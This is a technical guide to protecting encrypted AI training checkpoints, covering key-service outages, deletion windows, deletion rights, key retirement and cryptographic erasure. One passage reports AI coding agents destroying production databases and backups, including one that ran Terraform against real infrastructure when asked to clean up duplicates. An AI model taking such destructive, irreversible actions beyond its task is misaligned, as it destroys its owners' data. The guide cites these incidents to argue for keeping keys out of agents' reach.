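The design should explicitly rule out saving checkpoints unencrypted, because a programmer may add this as a well-meant fallback, catching the encryption error and saving the file anyway so as not to lose work. *The Intersection of Security and Reliability*, the opening chapter of O'Reilly's book on Google's practices, *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, illustrates the conflict between reliability and security with an electronically locked door. For safety, the door should unlock when the power fails so that people can get out, but then a burglar can get in by cutting the power. Checkpoint code that falls back to saving unencrypted files has the same weakness. An attacker who cannot use the wrapping key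 may still be able to block the network path to the key service, wait for the next save and copy the weights.

A checkpoint saved unencrypted during an outage can stay exposed after the key service returns. Because the save succeeds, no alarm goes off, and replication and backup jobs may copy the file to places nobody thinks to check. The storage system can reject any upload that does not use the expected wrapping key. That check does not work for files the developer encrypts before upload, because the storage service receives only bytes and cannot check how they were encrypted. In that case, the program writing the checkpoint has to refuse to save it unencrypted. An engineer can test this by blocking the key service and looking at what reaches the disk. The test should include temporary files, since a queue may spill the unencrypted checkpoint onto an unencrypted local disk.

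### Restarting without flooding the key service

When the service returns, every worker that was waiting may request its keys at once. AWS sets a default limit of 10,000 symmetric-key requests per second, or 20,000 in some regions, including Ohio. It raised the limit to 100,000 in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland in July 2024 (AWS, 2024). Customers can request a higher limit, except for keys in a CloudHSM key store. According to AWS's *Request quotas*, the limit applies to the whole account in a region, so saves, restores and unrelated applications all share it.

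Google Cloud enforces most of its limits loosely and serves requests above them if it has the capacity. Google Cloud's *Monitor and adjust Cloud KMS quotas* explains that if it doesn't, the caller gets a `RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED` error. Requests for keys in an external key store have a hard limit, so a developer who uses one should compare that limit with the number of key requests a full restart would make.

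An orderly restart is unlikely to cause serious problems. If 25,000 workers each open 20 files with separate data keys, they make 500,000 requests, which take 50 seconds at 10,000 per second. Retries are more dangerous because if each worker retries 20 times a second, the cluster sends 500,000 requests every second, and most of them fail, along with most of the account's other requests.

The usual remedy is to double the maximum wait after each failure, up to a cap, and to pick each actual wait at random below that maximum. With a cap of 60 seconds, the 25,000 workers would settle at about 830 requests per second. The last worker might then wait up to a minute after the service recovers, and delaying the whole job for that minute costs about $2,000 at the example's prices.

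Making one request per job removes most of the load on the key service. A coordinator fetches the data key and passes it to the workers over an authenticated, encrypted connection. If all the files in a checkpoint share a data key, this replaces 500,000 requests with one. However, every worker then receives a key to the entire checkpoint instead of only its own part, and the job needs a standby coordinator in case the first one fails. Using a separate data key for each file limits what one worker can open but requires one request per file.

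Microsoft Azure had a surge of this kind on 29 September 2026 in a different service, which looks up account information for Azure OpenAI in Sweden. A planned update cleared another service's caches at a busy time of day, and two software defects made most lookups bypass the cache. Within about 20 minutes, traffic to the lookup service rose to about 20 times its normal level. Retries added more, and the servers ran out of network connections. Their health check required a database connection, so the management software marked them unhealthy and kept restarting them. Adding computing capacity did not help. Service began to recover at 15:40, more than five and a half hours after customers were first affected, when engineers removed the database connection from the health check.

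A key agent could fail in the same way if its health check requires an answer from the key service. During an outage, the cluster's management software would then restart every agent, erasing the cached keys the run needs to continue. The check should test only whether the agent itself is working. Operators should also update the agents a few machines at a time, and randomize renewal times so that the keys loaded when the job started do not all need renewal at once.

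Azure had another surge the next day, when paused updates to network gateways resumed at the same time and the restarting gateways overwhelmed the service that supplies their configuration. Some gateways lost their connections entirely. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they loaded their last working configuration from local storage and recovered, more than three and a half hours before Microsoft fixed the underlying fault. A restarting training run can similarly use in-memory checkpoints and cached keys, but its software needs a time limit after which it stops calling the key service and uses them instead.

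### Finding circular dependencies

A restart can still fail if something it needs depends on the system that is down. O'Reilly's chapter describes how this happened at Google on 27 September 2012. Google had an internal password manager, built years earlier for a small group of system administrators. The transport team emailed thousands of employees that the WiFi password on the company's buses had changed, and they went to the password manager to look it up. The main copy of the service stopped responding under the load. The load balancer then sent the traffic to the backup copy, which also failed.

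The engineer on call, in New York, had never dealt with a failure of this service, because it had not failed in five years. Restarting it required a smart card for an HSM. Google kept these cards in safes in several offices around the world, but not in New York. A colleague in Australia went to fetch one but could not open the safe, because the combination was in the password manager.

Another colleague, in California, had memorized the combination of the safe there and took out a card, but the service rejected it with an obscure error message. The Australians then spent an hour drilling their safe open, but their cards produced the same message. After another hour, the team found that the green light on the card reader did not mean the card was the right way round. They turned the card over and the service started.

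Google had spare cards on different continents, which would have protected it against a fire in one office. But the cards in Australia were unusable until someone brought a drill, because opening their safe depended on the password manager that the cards were needed to restart. Nobody had noticed this circular dependency while the password manager was running.

A training cluster can have the same kind of circular dependency. The credential that workers use to call the key service may be in a secret store protected by a wrapping key. The recovery instructions may be on an internal website whose server has an encrypted disk. Administrators may need to log in through a system that itself depends on the key service. Google's internal key service underlies most of the company's storage and authentication, according to QCon's *Secrets at Planet-Scale*, so the people who repair such a service need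 access that does not depend on it.

To find the loops, an engineer can list each item that a cold restart needs and trace what that item needs in order to start. Each chain continues until it reaches something that works on its own, such as a card in a drawer, or returns to an earlier item, which makes it a loop.

Keeping one secret outside the systems it helps restart usually breaks the circular dependency. Google could have kept a sealed copy of the combination away from both the safe and the password manager. Anyone who finds such a copy can use it, so it needs its own protection and a record of who has opened it.

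## Choosing deletion windows and who may delete a key

Unlike an outage, a scheduled key deletion becomes permanent unless somebody cancels it before the deletion window ends. The window's length depends on the service and on settings that somebody may have chosen years earlier.

### From the request to the destruction

On AWS, the deletion of a wrapping key goes through these steps:

1. Someone with the right permission asks the KMS to schedule the deletion and may pick a window of 7 to 30 days. If they pick nothing, the window is 30 days.
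2. The key's state changes to "pending deletion", and the KMS refuses every request to encrypt or decrypt with it.
3. AWS records the request in the customer's audit log, with the length of the window and the planned date.
4. Until the window ends, anyone with permission to cancel can do so. The actual wait may be up to 24 hours longer than the one requested, and AWS shows the exact time in the key's description.
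5. AWS deletes the key along with its material, aliases and metadata, and writes a second log entry. Nobody can cancel after that.

The deletion window only gives people time to cancel the deletion. A training job can't use that time to move to another key, because the key stops working at step 2.

Google Cloud follows the same sequence but destroys one key version at a time, which makes a mistake harder to notice. If an administrator destroys version 1 of a key while a run is saving under version 4, every new save succeeds, and only checkpoints saved under version 1 become unreadable. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* also warns that destroying a key can sometimes cause the encrypted resources to be permanently deleted.

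Azure Key Vault splits key deletion into two commands. The first deletes the key but leaves it recoverable, which Microsoft calls soft delete. The second, a purge, destroys it. If nobody purges the key, Azure does so when the retention period ends.

### How the services compare

Some services allow much longer windows than the three largest clouds. Huawei Cloud's *Why Cannot I Delete a CMK Immediately?* gives a range of 7 to 1,096 days (three years). Oracle's *Deleting a Key* gives the same range as AWS and advises customers to back up a key before scheduling its deletion. Fortanix's key manager provides a window only if customers set up an "undo policy".

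| Service | Deletion window | Default | When someone sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | 7 to 30 days | 30 days | At each deletion request |
| Google Cloud KMS | 24 hours to 120 days; can be zero for import-only keys | 30 days | At the key's creation, then fixed |
| Azure Key Vault | 7 to 90 days | 90 days | At the vault's creation, then fixed |
| Oracle Cloud | 7 to 30 days | 30 days | At each deletion request |
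| Huawei Cloud | 7 to 1,096 days | The user chooses | At each deletion request |
| Fortanix key manager | Up to 180 days, with an undo policy | No window | In the policy for a group of keys |
| Self-hosted key server | Whatever its software enforces, possibly nothing | Varies | Varies |

Azure has the longest default window, but anyone with the purge permission can destroy a deleted key immediately unless an administrator has turned on purge protection, which is off by default. Most Azure services that use Key Vault, including Storage, require purge protection. A developer who encrypts checkpoints in their own software and calls Key Vault only to wrap data keys may never encounter that requirement, but should still turn the setting on. According to Microsoft, nobody can then turn it off or override it, including Microsoft.

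A Google Cloud customer should check each key's deletion window instead of assuming it is 30 days. Google made the window adjustable in 2021 (Galiette and Shah, 2021, *Built-in transparency, automation, and interoperability for Cloud KMS*), but it cannot be changed after the key is created. Google Cloud's documentation is also inconsistent, since the reference page for the command *gcloud kms keys versions destroy* still describes a 24-hour wait.

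### Routes around the window

A deletion window protects against only one way of losing a key. Several other actions make a key unusable without any waiting period, and some can destroy it.

| Action | Effect | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting imported key material on AWS | The key stops working at once | Yes, by importing the same material again, if a copy exists |
| Letting imported material expire | The same, without anyone acting that day | Yes, in the same way |
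| Deleting the key inside the customer's own HSM cluster | Requests fail, though the cloud key still looks enabled | Only from a cluster backup that contains the key |
| Deleting the key behind an external key store | The same | Only if the external key manager can restore it |
| Disconnecting an external key store | The cloud key becomes unavailable | Yes, by reconnecting it |
| Closing the AWS account | All the account's keys become inaccessible | Only by reopening the account, while AWS still allows that |
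| Purging a deleted Azure key without purge protection | The key is gone at once | Only from a backup of the key |

Customers generate imported key material elsewhere and load it into the cloud service. A key that has been rotated several times can have several pieces of this material. AWS's *Delete imported key material* explains that deleting or losing any piece permanently associated with the key makes the whole key unusable. An expiry date on the oldest piece, perhaps set by someone who has since left, could therefore block new saves as well as reads of old checkpoints. Re-importing the missing piece restores access only while the AWS key itself still exists, because its ciphertexts are tied to that key.

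Google Cloud allows a deletion window of zero for import-only keys. Customers can re-import the original key material after destruction, so recovery depends on whether they still have a copy.

When a cloud key is linked to an external key, the effect of deleting the cloud key depends on who manages the pair. AWS leaves the external key untouched, as does Google Cloud when the customer manages the external key manually. With coordinated keys, Google Cloud destroys its own key version and then sends the external key manager a request to destroy the external material. A developer using coordinated keys would therefore lose the external material too, unless the external key manager has its own deletion window.

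### Deleting multi-Region keys

A multi-Region key on AWS consists of a primary key in one region and replicas in others, all with the same key material. AWS will not destroy the primary while any replica exists.

Someone can schedule the primary's deletion at any time. The primary then enters a separate state, "pending replica deletion", in which nobody can use or replicate it. According to AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*, this state can last indefinitely. The primary's window starts only when AWS has deleted the last replica, not when someone schedules that replica's deletion. Suppose an administrator schedules both the primary and its only replica for deletion on 1 March, with 30-day windows. AWS deletes the replica on 31 March and the primary on 30 April, or up to a day later in each case. With the shortest windows, the whole process still takes 14 days.

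Deleting a replica is much less serious. Each replica has its own deletion window, which doesn't depend on the state of the other keys, and an administrator who deletes one by mistake can create it again from the primary. To remove the primary from a region and keep the replicas, an administrator first makes a replica the new primary. The old primary then becomes an ordinary replica, which the administrator can delete like any other.

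A replica in a second region therefore protects against a deletion request aimed at the primary alone. The run immediately loses use of the key in the primary's region, but the key material survives as long as the replica does. This protection is lost if the same person can delete both. AWS gives no deletion date for a primary that is waiting for its replicas to be deleted, so a monitoring script that looks for keys with a deletion date would miss it.

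### How long the window has to be

A window is long enough if somebody can notice the deletion and cancel it before the end. If *N* is the longest time it could take to notice and *A* the time needed to act, the window *W* has to satisfy

W > N + A

*A* includes finding out whether the deletion was intended and reaching someone authorized to cancel it. *N* varies far more because it depends on what alerts people to the deletion.

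AWS suggests an alarm that goes off when a person or application tries to use a key that is pending deletion. This suits a live run that keeps saving to S3. For an archive it usually comes too late. If someone reads an archived checkpoint once every *R* days and the deletion request falls at a random point between two reads, the chance that the window contains a read is *W*/*R*, as long as *W* is shorter than *R*. With a read every 90 days:

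- a 30-day window contains a read 30/90 of the time, or one time in three
- a 7-day window contains one 7/90 of the time, or about 8%

The read also has to leave enough time to act. If acting takes two days, the chances drop to 28/90 (31%) and 5/90 (under 6%). Irregular reads lower the chances further. If reads come at random, once every 90 days on average, there is about a 26% chance (e^(−120/90)) that none will fall within even Google's longest window of 120 days.

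Such an alarm cannot work if a developer gives the training machines only the public half of an asymmetric key, so that they can write checkpoints but not read them. AWS warns that people who have downloaded a public key can keep encrypting with it after somebody schedules the private key for deletion, and that they receive no error. The run would keep saving checkpoints that nobody will be able to open after the deletion window ends.

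The alarm therefore has to fire on the deletion request itself. For AWS, the log-search software maker Elastic has a detection rule that does this, *AWS KMS Customer Managed Key Disabled or Scheduled for Deletion*. It includes instructions for investigators to check the length of the deletion window and where the request came from. Google Cloud can send an alert when someone schedules a key version for destruction. The table below uses invented times to show how much the choice of alarm matters.

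| How the team finds out | Time to notice | Time to act | Window needed | Where that is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on the request, with someone always on call | 1 hour | 1 day | Just over 1 day | Every cloud service in the comparison |
| The same alarm, unread during a two-week holiday closure | 17 days | 2 days | Over 19 days | Every cloud service, but not with a 7-day window |
| A failed read of an archive used every 90 days | 90 days | 2 days | Over 92 days | Google Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Fortanix |
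| A failed read of an archive used once a year | 365 days | 2 days | Over 367 days | Huawei Cloud |

For keys that protect checkpoints, a deletion window of 30 days on AWS and at least as long elsewhere makes sense. Seven days is enough in theory if an alarm reports the deletion request and someone responds, but the plan should still work if that person misses one message, for example over a holiday. A Google Cloud customer with a rarely read archive can reasonably choose 120 days, even though Google Cloud recommends the 30-day default to customers without special requirements.

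The same alarm should cover ways of losing a key that bypass the deletion window. AWS logs the deletion of imported key material, but it logs an expiry only after the key has stopped working, so operators need a reminder well before the expiry date. If someone deletes a key inside the customer's HSM cluster or external key manager, the alarm has to come from that system's own logs.

On AWS, the person who requests deletion also picks the window, so a team that has decided on 30 days needs a rule to enforce it. A key's policy can deny requests with a short window, and an example policy from AWS denies windows of 21 days or less. Google Cloud lets an organization set a minimum of 7, 15, 30, 60, 90 or 120 days, but according to its *Control key version destruction*, the minimum applies only to new keys. Checkpoints encrypted under an older key with a 24-hour window stay exposed until the developer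 moves them to a new key.

### Who may delete a key, and who may cancel

The rights to use a key, disable it, schedule its deletion and cancel that deletion should have different holders, because mistakes with each have such different consequences. Training jobs need only to use the key. On-call security staff need to disable it quickly if they suspect a theft, and if they are wrong, saves and restores stop only until somebody enables the key again. Hardly anyone needs the right to schedule a deletion day to day, so an administrator can take it on for a planned retirement and then give it up. The right to cancel should be the most widely held of the administrative rights, because a mistaken cancellation only keeps an unwanted key for longer, which is easy to correct, and with more holders, someone can act sooner.

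Default arrangements often give all these rights to the same people. AWS's *Control access to key deletion* points out that identities with full administrator access, or full access to the KMS, can both schedule and cancel deletions if the account uses its general access policies to control keys. Its sample policy for key administrators also allows every action whose name begins with "Delete", including the deletion of imported key material, so removing only the right to schedule a deletion would leave a faster method available. The same policy lets administrators rewrite the key's policy, so they can restore any right a colleague has removed.

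Keeping the wrapping keys in their own AWS account is a simple way to get some separation between using keys and deleting them, because nobody can schedule a key's deletion from another account. Training jobs can have permission to use the keys from the training account, but even a full administrator of that account cannot delete them.

AWS customers can also deny an action across the whole organization. *KMS Key Protection*, a policy template from the cloud-security company Tamnoon, denies both scheduling a key's deletion and disabling a key. Tamnoon suggests testing it by creating a key and trying both actions. The template leaves a gap because it does not deny deleting imported key material. Disabling a key is also the quickest way to stop the use of a stolen credential, so an organization that adopts the template should exempt a small emergency role.

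In April 2026 AWS added a narrower rule that blocks deletion of a key according to how recently the KMS last used it (AWS, 2026). A policy can, for example, deny the deletion of any key used in the past 365 days. This works well for keys in regular use, but an archive's key eventually loses protection if nobody uses it. AWS began tracking use on 23 April 2026 in most regions, and it counts from that date for older keys with no recorded use. No key in those regions can reach 366 days without use before late April 2027, so the example policy blocks every deletion until then. The published examples also block disabling recently used keys, so a developer who copied them would be unable to disable an active key in an emergency until someone edited the policy. It would be better to apply the rule only to deletion.

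#### Requiring two people

Checkpoint keys are good candidates for two-person deletion approval where the service offers it. IBM Key Protect offers dual authorization for key deletion. Google Cloud customers can build something similar with two settings. An organization-wide rule requires a key version to be disabled before anyone can schedule its destruction, and custom roles ensure that no one person can do both. Two people then have to cooperate, and the time between their steps gives them a chance to see whether anything still depends on the key.

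AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* (2026) describes a general approval feature that protects only a predefined list of operations. In April 2026, AWS announced that it had added the import of root certificates into its payment-cryptography service, so a request can now need two or more approvers even if the requester already has permission (AWS, 2026). A developer should confirm that KMS key deletion is on the list before relying on the feature. An organization-wide denial can serve as a substitute if one person has to lift it and a different person has to schedule the deletion.

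Requiring approval to delete individual keys is of limited use if one person can delete the container that holds them. On IBM's ideas portal, a customer requested a two-person rule for deleting whole service instances, including those of Key Protect. The customer feared that a frustrated administrator could delete an instance during staff cuts just by retyping its name to confirm. On any cloud, a review of deletion rights should cover the vault, the service instance and the account as well as the key.

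### The case for short windows

Some owners want to delete a key quickly and permanently, for example because they have decided that a set of weights should no longer exist or have promised to erase it by a certain date. If a key is compromised, a long window also gives anyone who can cancel the deletion, including an intruder with administrator rights, more time to restore it. Google Cloud acknowledges that shorter windows allow timely crypto-shredding (erasing data by destroying its key), and suggests them for development and testing, where an unwanted destruction does less harm.

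The risk of a compromised key is a weaker reason for a short deletion window than it first appears. Disabling the key stops its use through the service almost at once, and so does scheduling its deletion with any window. A 30-day window therefore gives a thief who can only use the key no more access than a 7-day one. The shorter window does leave less time for somebody to re-enable the key or cancel its deletion, but tighter control over those two rights can provide much of the same protection without endangering the checkpoints.

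Destroying a key also does not affect copies that have already left the service, such as a data key stolen from memory. On Azure, someone with permission to back up a key can restore it to another vault, where the copy is fully independent of the original. Microsoft therefore advises against immediately disabling or deleting a key after such a theft, because that takes every service that depends on the key offline while the thief's copy still works. It recommends containing the breach, creating a new key in a clean vault, moving everything to it, and then disabling the old key. For checkpoints, that means encrypting the files again under new data keys, since rewrapping the old data keys would not stop someone who can already unwrap them.

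The case for a short window is stronger when the key is being deleted to erase data permanently, but the window is only part of the delay. Google may keep traces of the key material in its systems for up to 45 days after destruction, so complete removal can take up to 46 days with a 24-hour window and 75 days with a 30-day window. An AWS customer who needs faster erasure can use imported key material and delete it from the service without a waiting period, though the erasure is final only once every copy outside the service is also gone.

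A developer can use separate wrapping keys for files that need different deletion windows. A key with a short window can protect temporary files and test models, and a key with a long window can protect checkpoints worth keeping. The developer has to set up the separate keys before the first save, because destroying a wrapping key destroys it for every file it protects.

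## Retiring old keys without destroying archived checkpoints

Accidental key deletion threatens archived checkpoints more than live ones, because an archive's key looks unused. No job uses it for months, the engineers who chose it may have left, and destroying it causes no error until somebody tries to read the archive. By then the period for cancelling the deletion has usually ended.

### Why anyone needs an old checkpoint

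A team that discovers damage late in a run has to go back to a checkpoint saved before the damage began. SCOUT-style tests catch faulty chips fairly quickly, but a problem in the training data may be noticed only when somebody evaluates the finished model. Researchers may also want to run a new safety test on older models. A legal hold, a duty to keep material that may become evidence, can cover checkpoints that nobody has a technical use for. Google Cloud warns that destroying a key before the end of its data's retention period may break a regulatory requirement, even though the files still exist.

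In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists, partly because retiring models restricts research on them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and, on request, to developers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

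The commitment does not mention encryption, but to keep such a promise for weights stored only in encrypted form, a company also needs a working key for as long as it exists. The commitment covers much less than a full training archive. In the 13-billion-weight checkpoint that Maurya and colleagues measured, the weights took up 25 GB of about 173 GB, so a developer could keep a similar promise and still erase 86% of the bytes.

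### How keys get destroyed by accident

| Cause | What happens | Sign it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cost clean-up | Somebody deletes every key with no recent use | Deletion requests for many keys close together, often from a script |
| Removal of old versions after rotation | Somebody destroys an old key version once new saves use the next one | New checkpoints open and older ones fail |
| Infrastructure code | A command that removes a finished project also removes its key | A key deletion logged within minutes of the deletion of machines and disks |
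| Expired imported material | The expiry date passes | A key waiting for an import, with no deletion request in the log |
| Closed account | Somebody closes the account that holds the key | Every key in the account fails at once, and the charges for them stop |
| Storage retention longer than key retention | The key reaches the end of its planned life before the files do | Intact files, perhaps still locked against deletion, whose key somebody deleted according to policy |

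The log records of a key's deletion may disappear before anyone looks for them. AWS keeps 90 days of events in its default log history, and customers must store older entries separately. With a 30-day deletion window, the deletion request drops out of that history about two months after the key is destroyed. If an archive is read only once a year, the request would often be gone by the time anyone found that the archive could not be decrypted.

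AWS charges a monthly fee for every customer-managed key, including disabled ones, so administrators may be tempted to delete old keys to save money. In June 2026 AWS published a script that lists keys unused for a chosen number of days. The script also lists every key with no recorded use, whatever the threshold, and marks it with an asterisk. AWS started recording last use only in April 2026 in most regions, so a key last used to decrypt an archive in March 2026 gets the same asterisk as one that has never been used. AWS advises against deleting keys on this evidence alone, but an administrator who sees only the printed list could easily miss the difference.

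*Azure SQL Database unavailable after switching from BYOK CMK to service-managed TDE* (Linke, 2021) describes a database whose owner switched from a customer-managed key to one managed by Microsoft on 12 September. The switch worked, but when the owner revoked access to the old key on 28 September, the database became unavailable within minutes. Parts of its transaction log, a running record of changes, were still encrypted under the old key because the database had so little activity that it had not yet overwritten them. Restoring access to the key fixed the problem, which would have been impossible if the owner had destroyed the key.

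Linke also quotes Microsoft's advice to keep all previously used keys, because older backups still need them. The same applies to checkpoints, since moving the main copy to a new key leaves its backups and snapshots encrypted under the old one.

#### Infrastructure code and AI agents

Many teams describe their cloud resources in code and use a tool such as Terraform to create and remove them. If the code lists a wrapping key along with the project's machines, removing the project also requests the key's deletion.

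*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by alexeyondata, describes how an AI coding agent used Terraform to delete the production systems of the owner's online course platform in February 2026. The owner had moved to a new computer without the file in which Terraform records what it manages, so the agent created duplicate resources. When the owner asked it to remove them, the agent unpacked an older copy of the file, which listed the real systems, and ran the command that destroys everything listed. This deleted the database and its visible snapshots. AWS support found a snapshot that the owner could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

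AWS has no equivalent way to rescue a deleted wrapping key. A key is still safer than a database in one respect, because AWS imposes the deletion window on every caller. The same command could only have scheduled the key's deletion, leaving at least a week to cancel it. But the platform's users noticed the missing database immediately, while an archive's key could be pending deletion for the whole week without affecting anyone.

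In April 2026, another coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, a maker of rental-management software (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) counted 188 public reports of AI agents harming production systems without an attacker, including about 65 cases of deleted data, code or cloud resources. Their collection favors incidents dramatic enough for somebody to report.

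None of these reports describes a deleted encryption key or lost model weights, and there appears to be no public report of an AI agent destroying either. The risk to checkpoints is an inference from the agents' permissions, since an agent that can tear down a project often has rights over its keys. Keeping wrapping keys out of the project's code, in an account the agent cannot administer, prevents this kind of accident.

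### Finding every checkpoint that depends on a key

AWS does not record which files a wrapping key protects, or how many, so a customer has to work it out from past use. AWS's *Determine past usage of a KMS key* describes the main methods. Google Cloud offers a list of the resources a key protects.

| Source | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AWS last-used data | The time and type of the latest successful operation, usually within an hour | Anything before tracking began, all earlier operations, and which files still depend on the key |
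| AWS audit logs | Every call, who made it, and for S3 often the name of the file | Calls older than the stored logs, and files that nobody has touched in that time |
| Google Cloud usage tracking | The buckets, disks, snapshots and other resources that a key protects, often with the key version | Individual files in a bucket, and anything that developers encrypt in their own software |

AWS records last use separately for each copy of a multi-Region key, so the primary can look idle while a replica is used every day to open checkpoints. Neither the last-used data nor the logs show how a data key is used after it leaves the KMS.

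Google's list is more useful for archives because it can include resources that have not used the key for years. But Google Cloud lists a bucket if even one file in it uses the key, so the entry doesn't show whether the key protects one checkpoint or ten thousand. The list can be incomplete for a bucket whose files use more than 4,000 key versions, and someone with permissions for only one project sees only that project's resources. Google Cloud tells customers not to disable or destroy a key version based on this list alone.

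Keeping an inventory from the first save is more reliable than reconstructing one later. Each entry needs the checkpoint's name, the location and number of files in every copy, the wrapping key and version, and any labels bound to the encryption. It also needs the reason for keeping the checkpoint, the date until which it must stay readable, and the team responsible for it, since a named person may leave. For an old archive without an inventory, an engineer can scan the encryption metadata of every stored file. This metadata covers only the storage service's own encryption, so if developers encrypted the files before upload, the scan also has to read the headers their software wrote.

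### The retirement procedure

A key can be retired safely in this order:

1. **Find everything that depends on the key version.** Compare the inventory with a fresh scan, the stored logs and the provider's usage data, and explain every difference. Include snapshots, replicas and backups.
2. **Move the files to a new key.** Usually it is enough to re-wrap them, which means decrypting each data key with the old wrapping key and encrypting it with the new one. The checkpoint's own bytes do not change. If somebody may have stolen the data keys, the files need full re-encryption under new ones.
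3. **Test decryption without the old key.** Use an identity that has permission for the new wrapping key only. With access to both keys, a file that the move missed would still open, and the test would pass.
4. **Disable the old key for longer than the longest interval between reads.** Watch the logs for failed attempts to use it.
5. **Check retention duties, then schedule the deletion** with a long window.

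For step 2, S3 has been able to re-wrap files without moving the data since January 2026. According to AWS's *Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects* (2026), this works on files of any size and in any storage class, and a single batch job can switch a list of up to 20 billion files from one customer-managed key to another.

Re-wrapping counts as a use of the old key, so the key's last-used date becomes the date of the move. AWS's example policy for recently used keys forbids both disabling and deleting them, so a policy copied from it would block step 4 for a year. If the policy restricts only deletion, the team can disable the key at once, and the 365 days run at the same time as the wait.

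The last-used date is no help during that wait, because AWS updates it only after successful operations. An application that tries the disabled key every night leaves the date unchanged. The failed attempts appear in the audit log as `DisabledException`, and an alarm should report them.

Google Cloud's example for step 4 is a process that runs every quarter. The key should stay disabled until that process has finished successfully. This method can't show whether an archive with no regular reads still needs the key. For such an archive, the team can try to read every file while the key is disabled, or keep the disabled key indefinitely and pay the monthly fee. AWS recommends disabling a key instead of deleting it until the customer is confident that the key protects nothing.

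Disabling a key is normally reversible, but a storage service may delete data when the key is missing. The Register's *Forget snowmageddon, it's dropageddon in Azure SQL world* (2019) reports that Azure deleted some SQL databases during a network outage in January 2019, through a process designed to respond when customers removed their keys. Microsoft restored them from copies less than five minutes old. According to its guide at the time, databases cut off from their key vault by a firewall would be dropped within 24 hours. Before disabling a key, an operator should check how each dependent service currently handles a missing key and test the change on a copy.

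### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to retire one AWS wrapping key that has protected an archive for two years. Each checkpoint is 1.3 TB, the size of Lablup's, and has 204 files, as many as the one Maurya and colleagues measured. The other figures are invented.

| Part of the archive | Files | Data keys | Work needed to re-wrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 checkpoints encrypted by S3 | 81,600 | 81,600 | 81,600 file updates |
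| Second copies of 40 of them in another bucket | 8,160 | 8,160 | 8,160 file updates |
| 60 checkpoints that the developer's own software encrypted, with one data key each | 12,240 | 60 | 60 calls to the KMS, then 12,240 new file headers |
| Total | 102,000 | 89,820 | |

One batch job can handle all 89,760 S3 updates. If each data key takes one request to decrypt and another to encrypt, the whole archive requires about 180,000 requests to the key service. At AWS's default limit of 10,000 per second, the service could handle them in about 18 seconds, although the job itself will probably take longer. Re-encrypting the data itself would mean reading and rewriting 650 TB, which would take about 18 hours at an assumed 10 GB per second.

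The 60 checkpoints encrypted by the developer's software need the fewest calls and are the easiest to miss. S3 has no record that their contents depend on this wrapping key, because it received them already encrypted. If the team builds its list from S3's metadata alone, the batch job succeeds and every file on the list passes the decryption test, but 13% of the 460 checkpoints still depend on the old key. The team could find them in old audit logs, if somebody kept those. Otherwise it has to find them through the inventory or a failed read while the key is disabled.

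The test in step 3 doesn't require downloading the archive. S3 must decrypt a file's data key before returning any of its contents, so reading a few bytes from each of the 89,760 files tests all their data keys. The team may need to retrieve files in cold storage classes first. For the other 60 checkpoints, the team should open every header, because the software may have updated only some of a checkpoint's files. The team should also load several complete checkpoints, since a few readable bytes don't prove that the rest of a file is intact.

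If the longest gap between reads is a year and the team finishes testing and disables the key on 8 February 2027, it could schedule deletion 13 months later, on 8 March 2028. With a 30-day window, AWS would destroy the key around 7 April. The team would pay 13 months of fees for one key while it waits, which is trivial compared with the cost of storing 650 TB.

### Erasing a checkpoint on purpose

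An owner who has to erase a checkpoint can destroy its key much faster than they can overwrite hundreds of terabytes. Destroying the key also makes forgotten copies of the encrypted files unreadable.

The US standards agency NIST calls the method cryptographic erase. Its current guidance is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Revision 2; Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). The public draft of that revision (NIST, 2025) described sanitization as making access to data infeasible for a given level of effort. By that standard, a deletion message from a key service is part of the evidence, but the owner also has to show that nobody can obtain the key elsewhere.

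According to NIST (2025), the revision widened the types of keys that can be used for cryptographic erase and added guidance on zeroization, which means wiping a key from where it is stored. It also clarified when externally managed keys are "potentially acceptable". Keys in a cloud service may therefore qualify, but not automatically, so a developer who needs to claim compliance should check its own key service against the conditions.

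Backups that protect against accidental deletion can undermine this claim. For example, when the waiting period ends for a wrapping key held in an AWS CloudHSM cluster, AWS deletes the key from KMS and tries to delete its material from the cluster. If the cluster is disconnected, the material may stay there until the customer removes it by hand. AWS never removes the material from the cluster's backups, so a new cluster created from a backup may contain the deleted key.

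The owner can't rely on that surviving material for recovery. AWS ties ciphertexts to the original KMS key, so a new KMS key with identical material cannot decrypt the old data keys. But someone with the material and enough skill might find a way to decrypt them outside the KMS, so an erasure claim still has to account for the backups.

AWS advises customers to look up when they created the key and delete every cluster backup that might contain it. But those backups may also hold keys the customer wants to keep. It is safer to remove the unwanted key from the cluster, make a new backup, confirm that a cluster restored from it contains the keys to be kept, and only then delete the older backups.

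An owner who claims erasure also has to account for:

- escrow copies, which custodians hold for emergencies
- data keys wrapped a second time under another wrapping key, including by an earlier retirement
- data keys still in the memory of running machines
- unencrypted weights on the servers that ran the model

The second item is easy to overlook after a re-wrap. Destroying the old wrapping key at that point does not erase any data, because the new wrapping key decrypts the same data keys.

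### Separate keys for what to keep and what to destroy

Using separate wrapping keys for temporary and lasting files makes this conflict much easier to manage, as well as helping with deletion windows. A developer can give each released model a preservation key, with backups and tight limits on deletion. Temporary checkpoints can use a different key for each planned erasure date, with no long-lived backup. In CloudHSM, the two groups of keys need separate clusters, because a cluster backup can contain both. A full training checkpoint may need two keys if the developer has promised to keep the weights but wants to erase the optimizer state.

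A developer who later decides to preserve a temporary checkpoint only has to re-wrap the checkpoint's data keys under the preservation key and test the re-wrapped keys before the temporary key's deletion date.

Moving a checkpoint from a preservation key to a temporary key is harder than the reverse. Re-wrapping the main copy under the temporary key does not change older backups, whose data keys the preservation key can still decrypt. Destroying the preservation key would also make every other checkpoint under it unrecoverable, so the developer has to find and delete each old copy instead. Giving each model its own preservation key limits this problem to one model's files.

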